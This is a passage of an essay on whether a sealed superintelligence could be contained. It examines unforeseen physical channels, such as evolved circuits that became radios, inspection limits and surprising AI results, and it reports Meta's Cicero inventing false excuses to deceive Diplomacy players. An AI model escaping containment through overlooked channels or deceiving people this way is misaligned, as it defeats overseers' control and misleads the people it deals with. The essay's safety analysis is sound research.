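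Precautions also become less effective as the grade rises. More inspectors will find more of the overlooked cases. People who know the relevant science can often check a new use of it once they see the proposal, although Newcomb's example is not encouraging. Against the third grade, inspection may fail completely. The most plausible unforeseen means are therefore also the easiest to guard against. The modest conclusion requires only the first grade, and believing in that grade is not by itself a reason to believe in the third.

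Outside observers can find it hard to tell which grade a surprising feat belongs to. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares people facing a superintelligence to a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it can't imagine a ladder or a helicopter. Alexander thought he might be seeing such a helicopter in 2025, when people reported that OpenAI's o3 model could work out where almost any photograph had been taken. He tested it on pictures after removing their hidden location data. When shown a heap of rocks in Nepal with an invented country's flag planted on it, o3 correctly named an area just north-east of the village of Gorak Shep. It placed an almost featureless American plain within about 110 miles, but failed to locate a college dormitory room and a close-up of a lawn.

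Alexander found this slightly reassuring, because o3 seemed to rely on clues that people can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky. If so, the feat was of the first grade, familiar inference done extremely well. He also wondered whether impossible-looking things always seem ordinary once they have happened. The test doesn't show whether a much more capable system would stay within the first grade, but it does show that an observer's astonishment is poor evidence of a feat of the third grade.

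### What known laws exclude

Some feats are impossible for any agent, however clever. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei without removing protons. But only the chemical method is ruled out. Physicists have made traces of gold from lead in particle accelerators by knocking three protons out of the nucleus.

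Clarke's imaginary physicist of 1890 hears that bringing two pieces of uranium 235 together will release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. He checks the energy sources he knows, including chemical reactions, batteries, compressed gas and flywheels, and correctly finds that none could supply that much. His list omits the nucleus, so he wrongly concludes that the claim is nonsense. An engineer who blocks every route on list K and then declares the system safe makes the same mistake.

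Physicists now have a better reason to think that their list is complete for everyday purposes. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) explains that the details of physics at very small scales have little effect at larger ones. At the scale of ordinary matter, they affect electrodynamics and gravity only through a few numbers, such as the mass of the electron and the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. That is why engineers can build a bridge without studying quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the forces inside protons and neutrons. Physicists in 1890 had no theory of how small-scale physics affects larger scales, and they couldn't even explain why each element gives off its own colours of light. Even a deeper theory that looked nothing like the present one might give a computer at room temperature no new way to send a message.

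*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* goes further, arguing that known laws will also constrain a superintelligence, so even its better inventions may look familiar. That is plausible for a wing, whose shape depends on how air flows. But we can know the laws without knowing everything that can be done with them, just as Anna knows the rules but can't tell how the engine will beat her. Because physics is well understood, we have strong reason to doubt means of the third grade that depend on new physics, but hardly any reason to doubt means of the first two grades.

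It also doesn't justify confidence about psychology, which has no laws of comparable precision. The argument from rich domains is strongest here. According to *Strong uncontainability*, the human mind is complicated, much of how it works is unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. Some who fear superintelligence also seem to expect more surprises in psychology than in physics. *What's so dangerous about AI anyway?* expects a superhuman thinking machine to discover new laws of chemistry, biology and psychology "almost definitely", but says only that it "might even" discover new laws of physics.

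Still, ignorance of a domain prevents us from ruling out powerful means of acting in it, but does not show that any exist. Human psychology is complex enough that nobody knows all the ways a written message can influence its reader, but it does not follow that some message would make any reader unlock any door.

New facts may also have no practical use. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, expects more surprises from science, since astronomers discovered dark energy only recently, but doubts that they would transform technology as electromagnetism did. If dark matter consists of weakly interacting particles, for instance, he sees no clear way to build anything with them. His doubt is reasonable, but similar doubts have been wrong. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked people who expected to harness its energy. Clarke notes that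 the first chain reaction came only five years after Rutherford's death.

### What an empty sky can tell us

The other argument against strong uncontainability starts from the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations even though the universe has so many places where they could arise. If some undiscovered law allowed travel faster than light, a civilisation that found it could have reached us from very far away. The more powerful agents can become, the harder it is to explain why none has arrived. Their absence is therefore evidence that no agent, including a superintelligence, can have certain powers.

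How much evidence it provides depends on how likely we are to be alone. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the usual estimates go wrong by multiplying single best guesses. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Taking the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than 10^-43. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord combined published estimates in this way and found about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

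Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone thinks faster-than-light travel is as likely to be possible as not, and that there is a 10% chance we are alone in the observable universe. Suppose also that if such travel is possible, any other civilisation would have reached us by now. The chance of an empty sky is then 10% if such travel is possible and at most 100% if it is not. Seeing an empty sky lowers the probability that such travel is possible from 50% to about 9% at the lowest. This is useful evidence but not proof, and it would be weaker if we were more likely to be alone.

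Corbet instead explains the silence by a ceiling on technology that every civilisation reaches, well short of rebuilding star systems. If he were right, the sky would be better evidence of a limit on what any agent can do. But his explanation also relies on motives, since his civilisations give up exploring because they find little that is new and fear what their self-replicating probes might become. He admits that the weakest part of his argument may be the assumption that no civilisation wants to send out such probes, or the assumption that there are enough civilisations to bore each other. An empty sky is also evidence only about powers that would be visible from a great distance. We could not tell from it whether machines on a distant planet had found a new way to get messages out of sealed rooms.

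### The 11th century and the 21st

The most popular argument for strong uncontainability comes from history. People in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both were the same species. *Strong uncontainability* asks why we should suppose that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity's position against a hostile superhuman AI to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century".

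Clarke thought that Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci would be astonished by the workmanship of a helicopter or a diesel engine but could understand how it worked. A television set, a computer or a nuclear reactor would baffle them, because the components depend on things they had never heard of. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, extends Clarke's lists and admits that his choices are subjective. He puts genetically modified crops among the expected inventions, as another form of breeding, and DNA fingerprinting among the unexpected ones, although both depend on DNA. The lists are good evidence that people have often failed to foresee later technology, but they don't reliably measure how often.

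A larger difficulty is that the centuries differ in much more than what people know. A modern engineer who went back alone to the 11th century would understand air conditioning but have no electric motor, suitable tubing or refrigerant. Similarly, the English mathematician Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the early 19th century, but he was a century early and the idea gave him little practical power. According to Fabius Maximus, he received £17,000 from the government and devoted the rest of his life to building such a machine, but could not finish it because nobody could yet make cogs and gears precisely enough.

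The 21st century would defeat the 11th with factories, trained workers and the results of many experiments, as well as with better ideas. A superintelligence built today would not start with an extra thousand years of any of these. But it could use existing factories, if people let it or did not realise what they were making. That removes Babbage's difficulty for any plan that needs only present-day parts. The missing experiments matter more for the third grade, where the machine would have to discover facts that later centuries would have learned partly through experiments.

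Some of those facts may already be implicit in existing data. Clarke tells how the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which splits light into its colours, soon proved him wrong. Clarke is too generous in excusing Comte on the grounds that nobody could have imagined such an instrument, since Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight some twenty years before Comte wrote. People did not yet know that each element produces its own pattern of lines, which Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen established around 1860. A better reasoner might have guessed this decades earlier, but to confirm it he would still have had to heat chemicals in a flame and look, as Kirchhoff and Bunsen did.

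Past thinkers were better at foreseeing what people would achieve than how they would achieve it. In the 13th century, Roger Bacon described ships that one man could steer without rowers, chariots that moved without animals, and flying machines, but he knew nothing of the engines that would drive them. Alexander describes a similar reply to the chimpanzee comparison, which is that people can't build starships but can tell stories about them, so they would already have imagined a starship built by a superintelligence. This suggests listing results to prevent instead of methods to block. A medieval guard who had read Bacon could have planned for an enemy arriving by air without knowing how it would fly. For a sealed computer, the result to prevent is unapproved information leaving the room. That is easy to state, but to be sure of preventing it, the engineers would have to know every way information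 can leave.

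## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had not planned for

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers connected with the University of Sussex produced electronic circuits using an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search method that varies candidate designs, keeps those that score best, and repeats. The circuits worked in ways the researchers had not intended and could not always explain. Some picked up radio waves, although nobody had tried to build a radio. The algorithm has no understanding of physics, yet it found a channel its designers had not listed, so the experiments are unusually direct evidence for premise 3.

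### Evolution on a real chip

An evolutionary algorithm usually stores each design as a string of digits. It starts with random strings and scores each one by testing the design it describes. Higher-scoring strings are more likely to become parents, and the algorithm makes the next generation by swapping sections between parents and changing a few digits at random.

Researchers often run the tests in a simulation, which can be quicker than building each design and needs no supervision. But the programmer must specify how each outside influence changes the simulated sensors, as Bird, Layzell and colleagues point out in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. Programmers also leave out whatever they think is irrelevant, because the simulation would otherwise take too much computing. The algorithm may combine the simulated effects in surprising ways, but it cannot use anything the programmers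 did not include.

The alternative is to test every design on real hardware. A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip made of many small cells, and software can change what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. A computer loads a string onto the chip, sends in a test signal and measures the output. Any physical effect that changes the output can change the score, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

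Engineers normally suppress physical effects that their designs don't account for. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, give the example of digital design, which treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. A real transistor passes through all the voltages in between, so designers add a clock that makes each part of the circuit wait until the others have settled. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't rely on this simplified picture, so the experimenter can leave out the clock and let the intermediate voltages affect the result.

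### A circuit that told two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the evolution of a circuit meant to give a high voltage for one of two signals and a low voltage for the other. The signals switched on and off at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, so their cycles lasted a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second. A circuit with a clock can easily tell them apart by counting ticks, but Thompson provided no clock and no outside components, only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, and the circuit had to distinguish lengths of time roughly 100,000 times longer than that, which many people thought could not be done.

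Each design was a string of 1,800 bits, and each generation had 50 designs. Thompson tested each design with five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. This gave partial credit to poor designs. His earlier experiments, which had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed.

The best design in the first generation gave a constant five volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage against time, and by about generation 4,100 the last occasional errors had gone. Thompson let the algorithm run to generation 5,000, which took about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, or about two weeks of testing.

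To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells made a difference, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. When he fixed the output of one cell, performance collapsed, although no other cell used that output. He suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998), a magazine article based on a visit to the laboratory, reports that the most likely explanation was electromagnetic coupling, in which cells in effect send each other tiny radio signals. Chip designers take care to prevent this.

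Nobody fully explained the timing. Later tests showed that while the input was high, all activity in the circuit stopped within a few tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input's falling, the output correctly showed how long it had been high, so something in the chip must have stored that information. According to Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, it may have been parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of a circuit's parts to store charge. It is unclear which known effect the circuit used, but nothing suggests that it used an unknown law. The circuit therefore belongs to the second of the three grades of unforeseen means, a new use of known physics.

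Later accounts make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Taubes writes that Thompson's circuits failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees, or if he loaded them onto another chip of the same type. In Thompson's own paper, the circuit worked perfectly across the whole 10°C range in which it had evolved. When he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, it made brief errors but was still right most of the time. When he moved the design to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but after 100 more generations the population again included a perfect design. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

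Other evolved circuits have worked less well when moved to new chips. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used modern chips to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously and then stopped the output until the chip cooled. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe another team's evolved oscillator that ran at only a slightly different frequency on a new chip.

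According to Whitley and colleagues, this line of research stopped for nearly two decades because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and the settings format of later chips was secret. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a tone discriminator later evolved on a modern chip, so Thompson's success did not depend on a peculiarity of one 1990s product.

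### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell also wanted to evolve an oscillator. Engineers usually set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a design without them. He built a board on which a computer could connect plug-in components in any combination by setting about 1,500 switches in less than a thousandth of a second. He plugged in ten transistors and chose a target frequency of 25 kHz.

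Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation in his preliminary trials, the algorithm had nothing to improve on. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even if it was only noise.

The equipment took 20 readings of the output, one every ten-thousandth of a second. A circuit's score started with the average strength of its signal. If the average frequency was above 60 Hz, which ruled out hum from the 50 Hz mains supply, the circuit also earned a bonus. This bonus was largest at 25 kHz and shrank in proportion to the distance from it. The formula multiplied the bonus by the lowest frequency reading divided by the highest, so only a steady signal earned all of it. For example, a signal that ranged from 20 to 25 kHz and averaged 22.5 kHz would earn 72% of the maximum bonus, which is 90% for closeness to 25 kHz multiplied by 80% for steadiness.

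Of the 20 runs, 10 produced true oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and outputs of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how these circuits oscillated. When they replaced the transistors with supposedly identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. The circuit did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected it to have.

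Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. On an oscilloscope, their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond test for the circuits to score well. Such a receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's printed metal tracks served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms.

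The evidence for the radio is partly indirect. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone put a hand near the board and fell if that person was electrically grounded. This confirms that the input was extremely sensitive but does not identify the source of the signals. Bird and Layzell state that the signals came from the PCs but do not describe how they traced them. Switching those PCs off would have been a more direct test.

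### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them. A little current could flow through the instrument to ground, and a circuit that depended on this path stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell report that a simulated circuit worked when it included a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, which confirms the explanation. An engineer listing the board's connections would surely have included the oscilloscope, but probably as a measuring instrument and not as part of the circuit.

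Some of the true oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A tiny disturbance had apparently got through the filters on the power supply. Once the computer set the circuits up again, they worked with the iron on or off. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, so they may have depended on a stored charge that only the original order produced.

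Taubes similarly reports that some of Thompson's circuits came to rely on the activity of the test PC as it ran the evolutionary algorithm. One failed at a public demonstration after Thompson had slightly changed the program.

### How far a receiver supports the argument

These circuits show that a list of channels can be incomplete even for a ten-transistor board whose builders understood it well. No superintelligence was involved. The radio is therefore good evidence for the weak form of premise 3, which the modest conclusion depends on.

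A superintelligence might find far more than the radio that blind search found, but the experiments did not compare blind search with intelligence. The algorithm could rewire real hardware and measure the result thousands of times, an advantage that a confined mind might lack. It was also not limited by preconceptions about what a circuit-board track was for, though a clever designer could set these aside.

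The scoring also made the discovery easier. Layzell had deliberately rewarded amplification, and he checked steadiness for only two thousandths of a second. A longer test would probably have given the radios lower scores, since their frequencies fluctuated. Nobody had tried to keep radio waves out, although a metal enclosure around the board would have stopped most of them. The radio is therefore a better example of an algorithm using an overlooked channel than of one getting past a safeguard.

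The evolved circuits received signals but did not send any. The main worry about a sealed computer is that information will get out, as in Arbital's story of a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio to reach the internet. Under Layzell's scoring, a circuit would have gained nothing by transmitting. Trial and error is also harder to use for sending than for receiving. Layzell's algorithm got a score after every test, but a system in a sealed room can't tell which of its attempts has reached a distant receiver unless it gets a reply. Otherwise, it would have to work out what was likely to succeed from its knowledge of physics and of the receiver.

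The PCs in the laboratory were ordinary digital machines that unintentionally gave off radio signals. If Bird and Layzell are right that their circuit picked up these signals, the experiment included an unplanned transmitter as well as an unplanned receiver. The experiment does not show that a program could have used the signals to send a message. Thompson's failed demonstration suggests that a circuit can pick up some trace of which program a computer is running, but his circuit was attached to the computer, so the trace may have travelled along the wires.

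People used an oscilloscope, a hand and ordinary electronics to discover what the radio circuits were doing. This is reassuring evidence that inspection can work, at least for means of the first two grades. But they had to look at the signal itself, because a radio could get the same score as a moderately good oscillator. The circuits that did what Layzell wanted were harder to explain than the ones that did not, so an inspector who investigated only suspicious results would have missed the stranger physics.

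The evolved circuits often worked only in conditions like those in which they had evolved. A receiver that relies on the PCs in one laboratory is of little use elsewhere. The tests may be more responsible for this than evolution itself. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms in stable environments, which are free to specialise. Thompson planned to test each design on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only robust designs would score well. By the time Taubes visited, he was using five chips, some of them the equivalent of factory seconds. Thompson was not certain that the plan would work, but it was reasonable, and a more capable search might make its discoveries robust in the same way.

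### Why the search needed a real board

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had constructed its own sensor. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where none did. Whenever the dish responded as Pask wanted, he allowed it more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day he trained one dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, and he grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

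In their view, Pask's dish and Layzell's board could develop new sensors because both were in the physical world, their parts had no fixed function, and those parts were sensitive to many kinds of influence. A program on an ordinary computer also runs on physical parts that respond to heat and electrical noise, but the clock and the rules of digital design hold each transistor to a fixed role. The program can affect which transistors switch and when by choosing what to compute, but it cannot rewire them as Layzell's algorithm could. Engineers can therefore make this kind of discovery much less likely by restricting what the hardware does, although they lose the efficiency Thompson was looking for.

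Bird and Layzell also argue that nobody could, in practice, have evolved the radio in a simulation. A programmer would have had to think of the PCs' radio signals to include them, and would then already have listed them as a possible channel. Harding and colleagues describe a case that fits this account. In a simulation of transistors designed to run near absolute zero, an evolutionary algorithm made a logic gate that used random noise from heat. It could do so only because the researchers had included the noise in the simulation and set the temperature slightly too high for such transistors.

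The argument applies to a superintelligence only in part. Unlike the algorithm, a superintelligence could reason about what a simulation had omitted, and anyone who knows electromagnetism can work out that a metal track might act as an aerial. But it could not work out from general laws how strong the signals from a particular PC are, or how one transistor differs from another of the same type. Layzell's circuits depended on those details, and even he and Bird could not reproduce the true oscillators from what they knew of the parts. A superintelligence might therefore think of a new physical channel by reasoning alone, but it would probably need physical trials to make the channel work. Its makers could limit those trials by controlling which instruments and measurements it can use, provided they allow for the possibility that an instrument such as an oscilloscope also affects the circuit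 it measures.

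## Unexpected solutions found by AI systems

The algorithm that produced Layzell's radio had no built-in knowledge of electronics. Newer AI systems learn from experience, and some have also learned from much of what experts have written. If they find effective options that experts had missed, that is further evidence for premise 3. The strength of that evidence depends on the options' grade and on whether experts could recognise them once they saw them.

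### Two collections of anecdotes

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people working on them. Researchers involved gave new first-hand accounts for 16 of these, and the rest come from interviews and publications. Many of the systems used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring a higher numerical reward. The collection mostly leaves out tests designed to see whether a system would manipulate or threaten people. Most of the surprises arose while researchers were trying to do something else, so they are harder to dismiss as staged.

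*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the model for this work, presents a "greatest hits" of 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions solicited on mailing lists. In one well-known story, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for speed over the ground, hoping for interesting ways of walking or crawling. Some grew into tall, stiff towers that fell over, which moved them quickly for a few seconds. This is an unforeseen means of the first grade, an overlooked case of a known kind, because everyone knows that tall things fall over.

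Neither collection can show how often AI systems behave unexpectedly, because the stories were chosen for being surprising. If one training run in 10,000 produced a good story, a million runs would produce 100 of them, more than the two collections contain together. Dharna and colleagues' claim that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI" may be true, but the collections can't establish it. They also leave out some important cases, because researchers can report only the surprises they notice. If a system earned its score by strange means and nobody looked into how, it would not appear.

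A single overlooked option is enough to support the modest conclusion. Dharna and colleagues draw much the same lesson when they write that nobody can guarantee the safe deployment of an AI that gets round its guardrails in creative ways. The strong conclusion depends on how likely overlooked options are, so supporting it requires an estimate of how often they occur.

### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, and players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line on move 37 of the second game.

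David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. In the company's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the match to colleagues when he broke off. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers that they spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won, and Silver attributes the win to the pattern the move made in the middle of the board.

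Thirty-six stones had been played before AlphaGo's Move 37, leaving about 325 empty points. Any professional could have listed them all, so the move, like a chess engine's moves, came from a set of options that people knew completely. But an expert listing the *good* moves would have left it out. Engineers who block only the routes they expect to work are relying on a similar list, and they can leave open a route that they thought of but dismissed.

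Poker players had also overlooked an effective tactic. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals, partly by making "overbets", which are bets far larger than the money already in the pot. According to Noam Brown, who led the research, it might bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Good players had ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players. Each evening the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand the program had held, most of which they would never have seen in an ordinary game, but they still couldn't work out how to counter its play in time, and they lost.

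People did eventually learn from these programs. Overbets are now much more common in high-stakes poker. AlphaGo Zero, a later program that taught itself by playing against itself for 40 days, rediscovered corner patterns that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own, which professionals now study. Lanctot cites 2023 research by Shin and colleagues that found human play had improved. So experts could recognise the new moves as good, but often only after seeing how the games turned out.

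### An experiment that looked impossible

Dharna and colleagues also cite quantum optics experiments that a computer program proposed and that people dismissed as impossible before physicists confirmed that they worked. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna wrote the program, called Melvin, to find ways to produce complicated forms of *entanglement*, a link between particles that makes their measurements agree more closely than any classical theory allows. Melvin combined lasers, crystals, mirrors and other standard parts at random, calculated what light would come out, and kept the arrangements that met the team's criteria. It also saved useful arrangements to use as single parts in later designs.

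One idea from this work uses crystals that occasionally turn one photon into a pair. Suppose two such crystals are lined up so that photons from the first leave along exactly the same paths as photons from the second. Nothing about a pair then shows which crystal made it, so quantum theory requires physicists to add the two possibilities together instead of choosing between them. If something between the crystals changes the photons from the first, the two possibilities differ and the pair is entangled. Adding more crystals gives more possibilities and richer entanglement.

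Physicists had overlapped photon paths in a simpler experiment in the early 1990s, so this was a new use of known physics, which is the second grade. Here "impossible" meant that the physicists did not expect those parts to do that job. Melvin calculated everything from ordinary quantum theory, so it could not have proposed anything the theory forbids, and experts could check its designs by repeating the calculation and then building the apparatus.

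Unlike Layzell's algorithm, Melvin ran entirely in simulation, using only physics its programmers had put in. Its results still surprised them because they had not worked out what the parts could do in combination. Keeping a system away from laboratory equipment would therefore do little to prevent discoveries of this kind.

### Honest messages and a false excuse

Some of the anecdotes are about people rather than physics. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played the board game Diplomacy against people, negotiating in ordinary English. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then reveal their troops' orders all at once, so they can break their promises.

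Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, explains that its messages had to match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. This was strategic, because players stop trusting someone who lies too often. Cicero first generated several possible messages that were honest about its intentions, and a filter then rejected any that would put it at a disadvantage. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, every honest message would give the plan away, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing.

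If the system was still trying to work with a player it had just annoyed, it would often open the next round with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players frequently accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with it, as long as it didn't use the excuse repeatedly on the same person. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up the line from its training data, where people often say such things after a silence.

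Cicero kept to the letter of its task, because the requirement applied to its plans and the excuse was a false statement about the past. Nobody had designed the trick, although each part of it followed from something the developers had built. People have long made excuses of this kind, so this case again belongs to the first grade. The developers could recognise the trick because they knew about the filter and could work out why Cicero had gone quiet, while the ally had only the apology to go on. An inspector who reads a system's messages without knowing how the system chose them likewise lacks the information needed to recognise such a trick.

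### A proof too long to read

The complaint that the systems were only playing games applies less to results from the autumn of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the estimate given by a smooth formula. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, reading it once would take more than ten years of full-time work.

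Mathematicians nevertheless knew within about a day that the proof was correct. Alpöge had released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

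Experts could therefore recognise the answer as correct before they understood it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage looks forward to learning more about the proof "as we collectively come to understand it". That may not take long, since by October human experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement, covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

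The three grades fit mathematics awkwardly, because a proof adds no new facts about the physical world. It draws out consequences of axioms that mathematicians already accept, as a chess engine does with the rules of chess. The second grade is closest. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the problem, and it relies on a known construction called a theta lift. The number of theta lifts that Claude suggested chaining together astonished Alpöge. It was √X for a sum of length X, so a sum with a million terms would need about a thousand.

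It is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to the AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. The collaboration shows only that Claude did not do it alone. Persiflage says he doesn't know how much to credit to Alpöge's skill with AI and how much to better models and more computing power. An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less help. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis in August 2026 but produced a new result about it as an unintended by-product, which Alpöge and a colleague then had to study to understand.

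The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best answer so far to the worry that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's point that one could reasonably ask this about earlier successes. Over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. The experts were far off about when the proof would come, although they had known for more than 150 years exactly what the result would be.

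### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Many computer systems sign data using *elliptic curves*, mathematical objects that a US standard fixed in 2000. The designers derived each curve by putting an arbitrary starting number, or seed, through a scrambling function called a hash. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best available story, which was that NSA employee Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

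Solinas died in 2023 without recovering the phrase said to have produced the NIST elliptic curve seeds. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for finding it and described the task as a "historical password cracking challenge". In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee did not mention the passphrase story, and Claude had the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on the computer's clock, rather than from a joke phrase.

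Once someone proposes this procedure, anyone can check it. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the published seeds with his own version. For example, if the generator starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and produces 20 bytes at a time, the 1,842nd batch is the seed of the curve called P-256. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and if each gives 10,000 candidate seeds, there are roughly 6 × 10^11 candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that any candidate would match a particular seed by luck is less than one in 10^36. The match is therefore conclusive, although Valsorda still can't explain why about half the seeds that the procedure accepts never appeared in the standard.

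This looks like a feat and clearly belongs to the first grade. Starting a random number generator from the clock is one of the first things a programmer would think of. People missed it for years because they trusted a recollection and searched among English sentences, so Claude may have had an advantage because it hadn't heard the story. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* warns, fairly, that hindsight makes other people's surprise look foolish. Even so, how long a puzzle has gone unsolved is a poor measure of the intelligence needed to solve it.

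Other surprises also depend heavily on the observer. Diplodocus, a Diplomacy program that played without messages, did well by building up Germany as a naval power, which left its land border weak. Zijlstra admits that he and other experts could probably improve their average results by copying it, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise win. People had avoided the strategy partly because they disliked risk. In another anecdote, a small learning program playing a repeated game found a way to extort cooperation from its opponent. Theorists had discovered the same method less than fifteen years before. As Dharna and colleagues say, with slightly different timing it would have counted as the machine's discovery, though the program would have been no more clever.

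### Attacks that reviewers had missed

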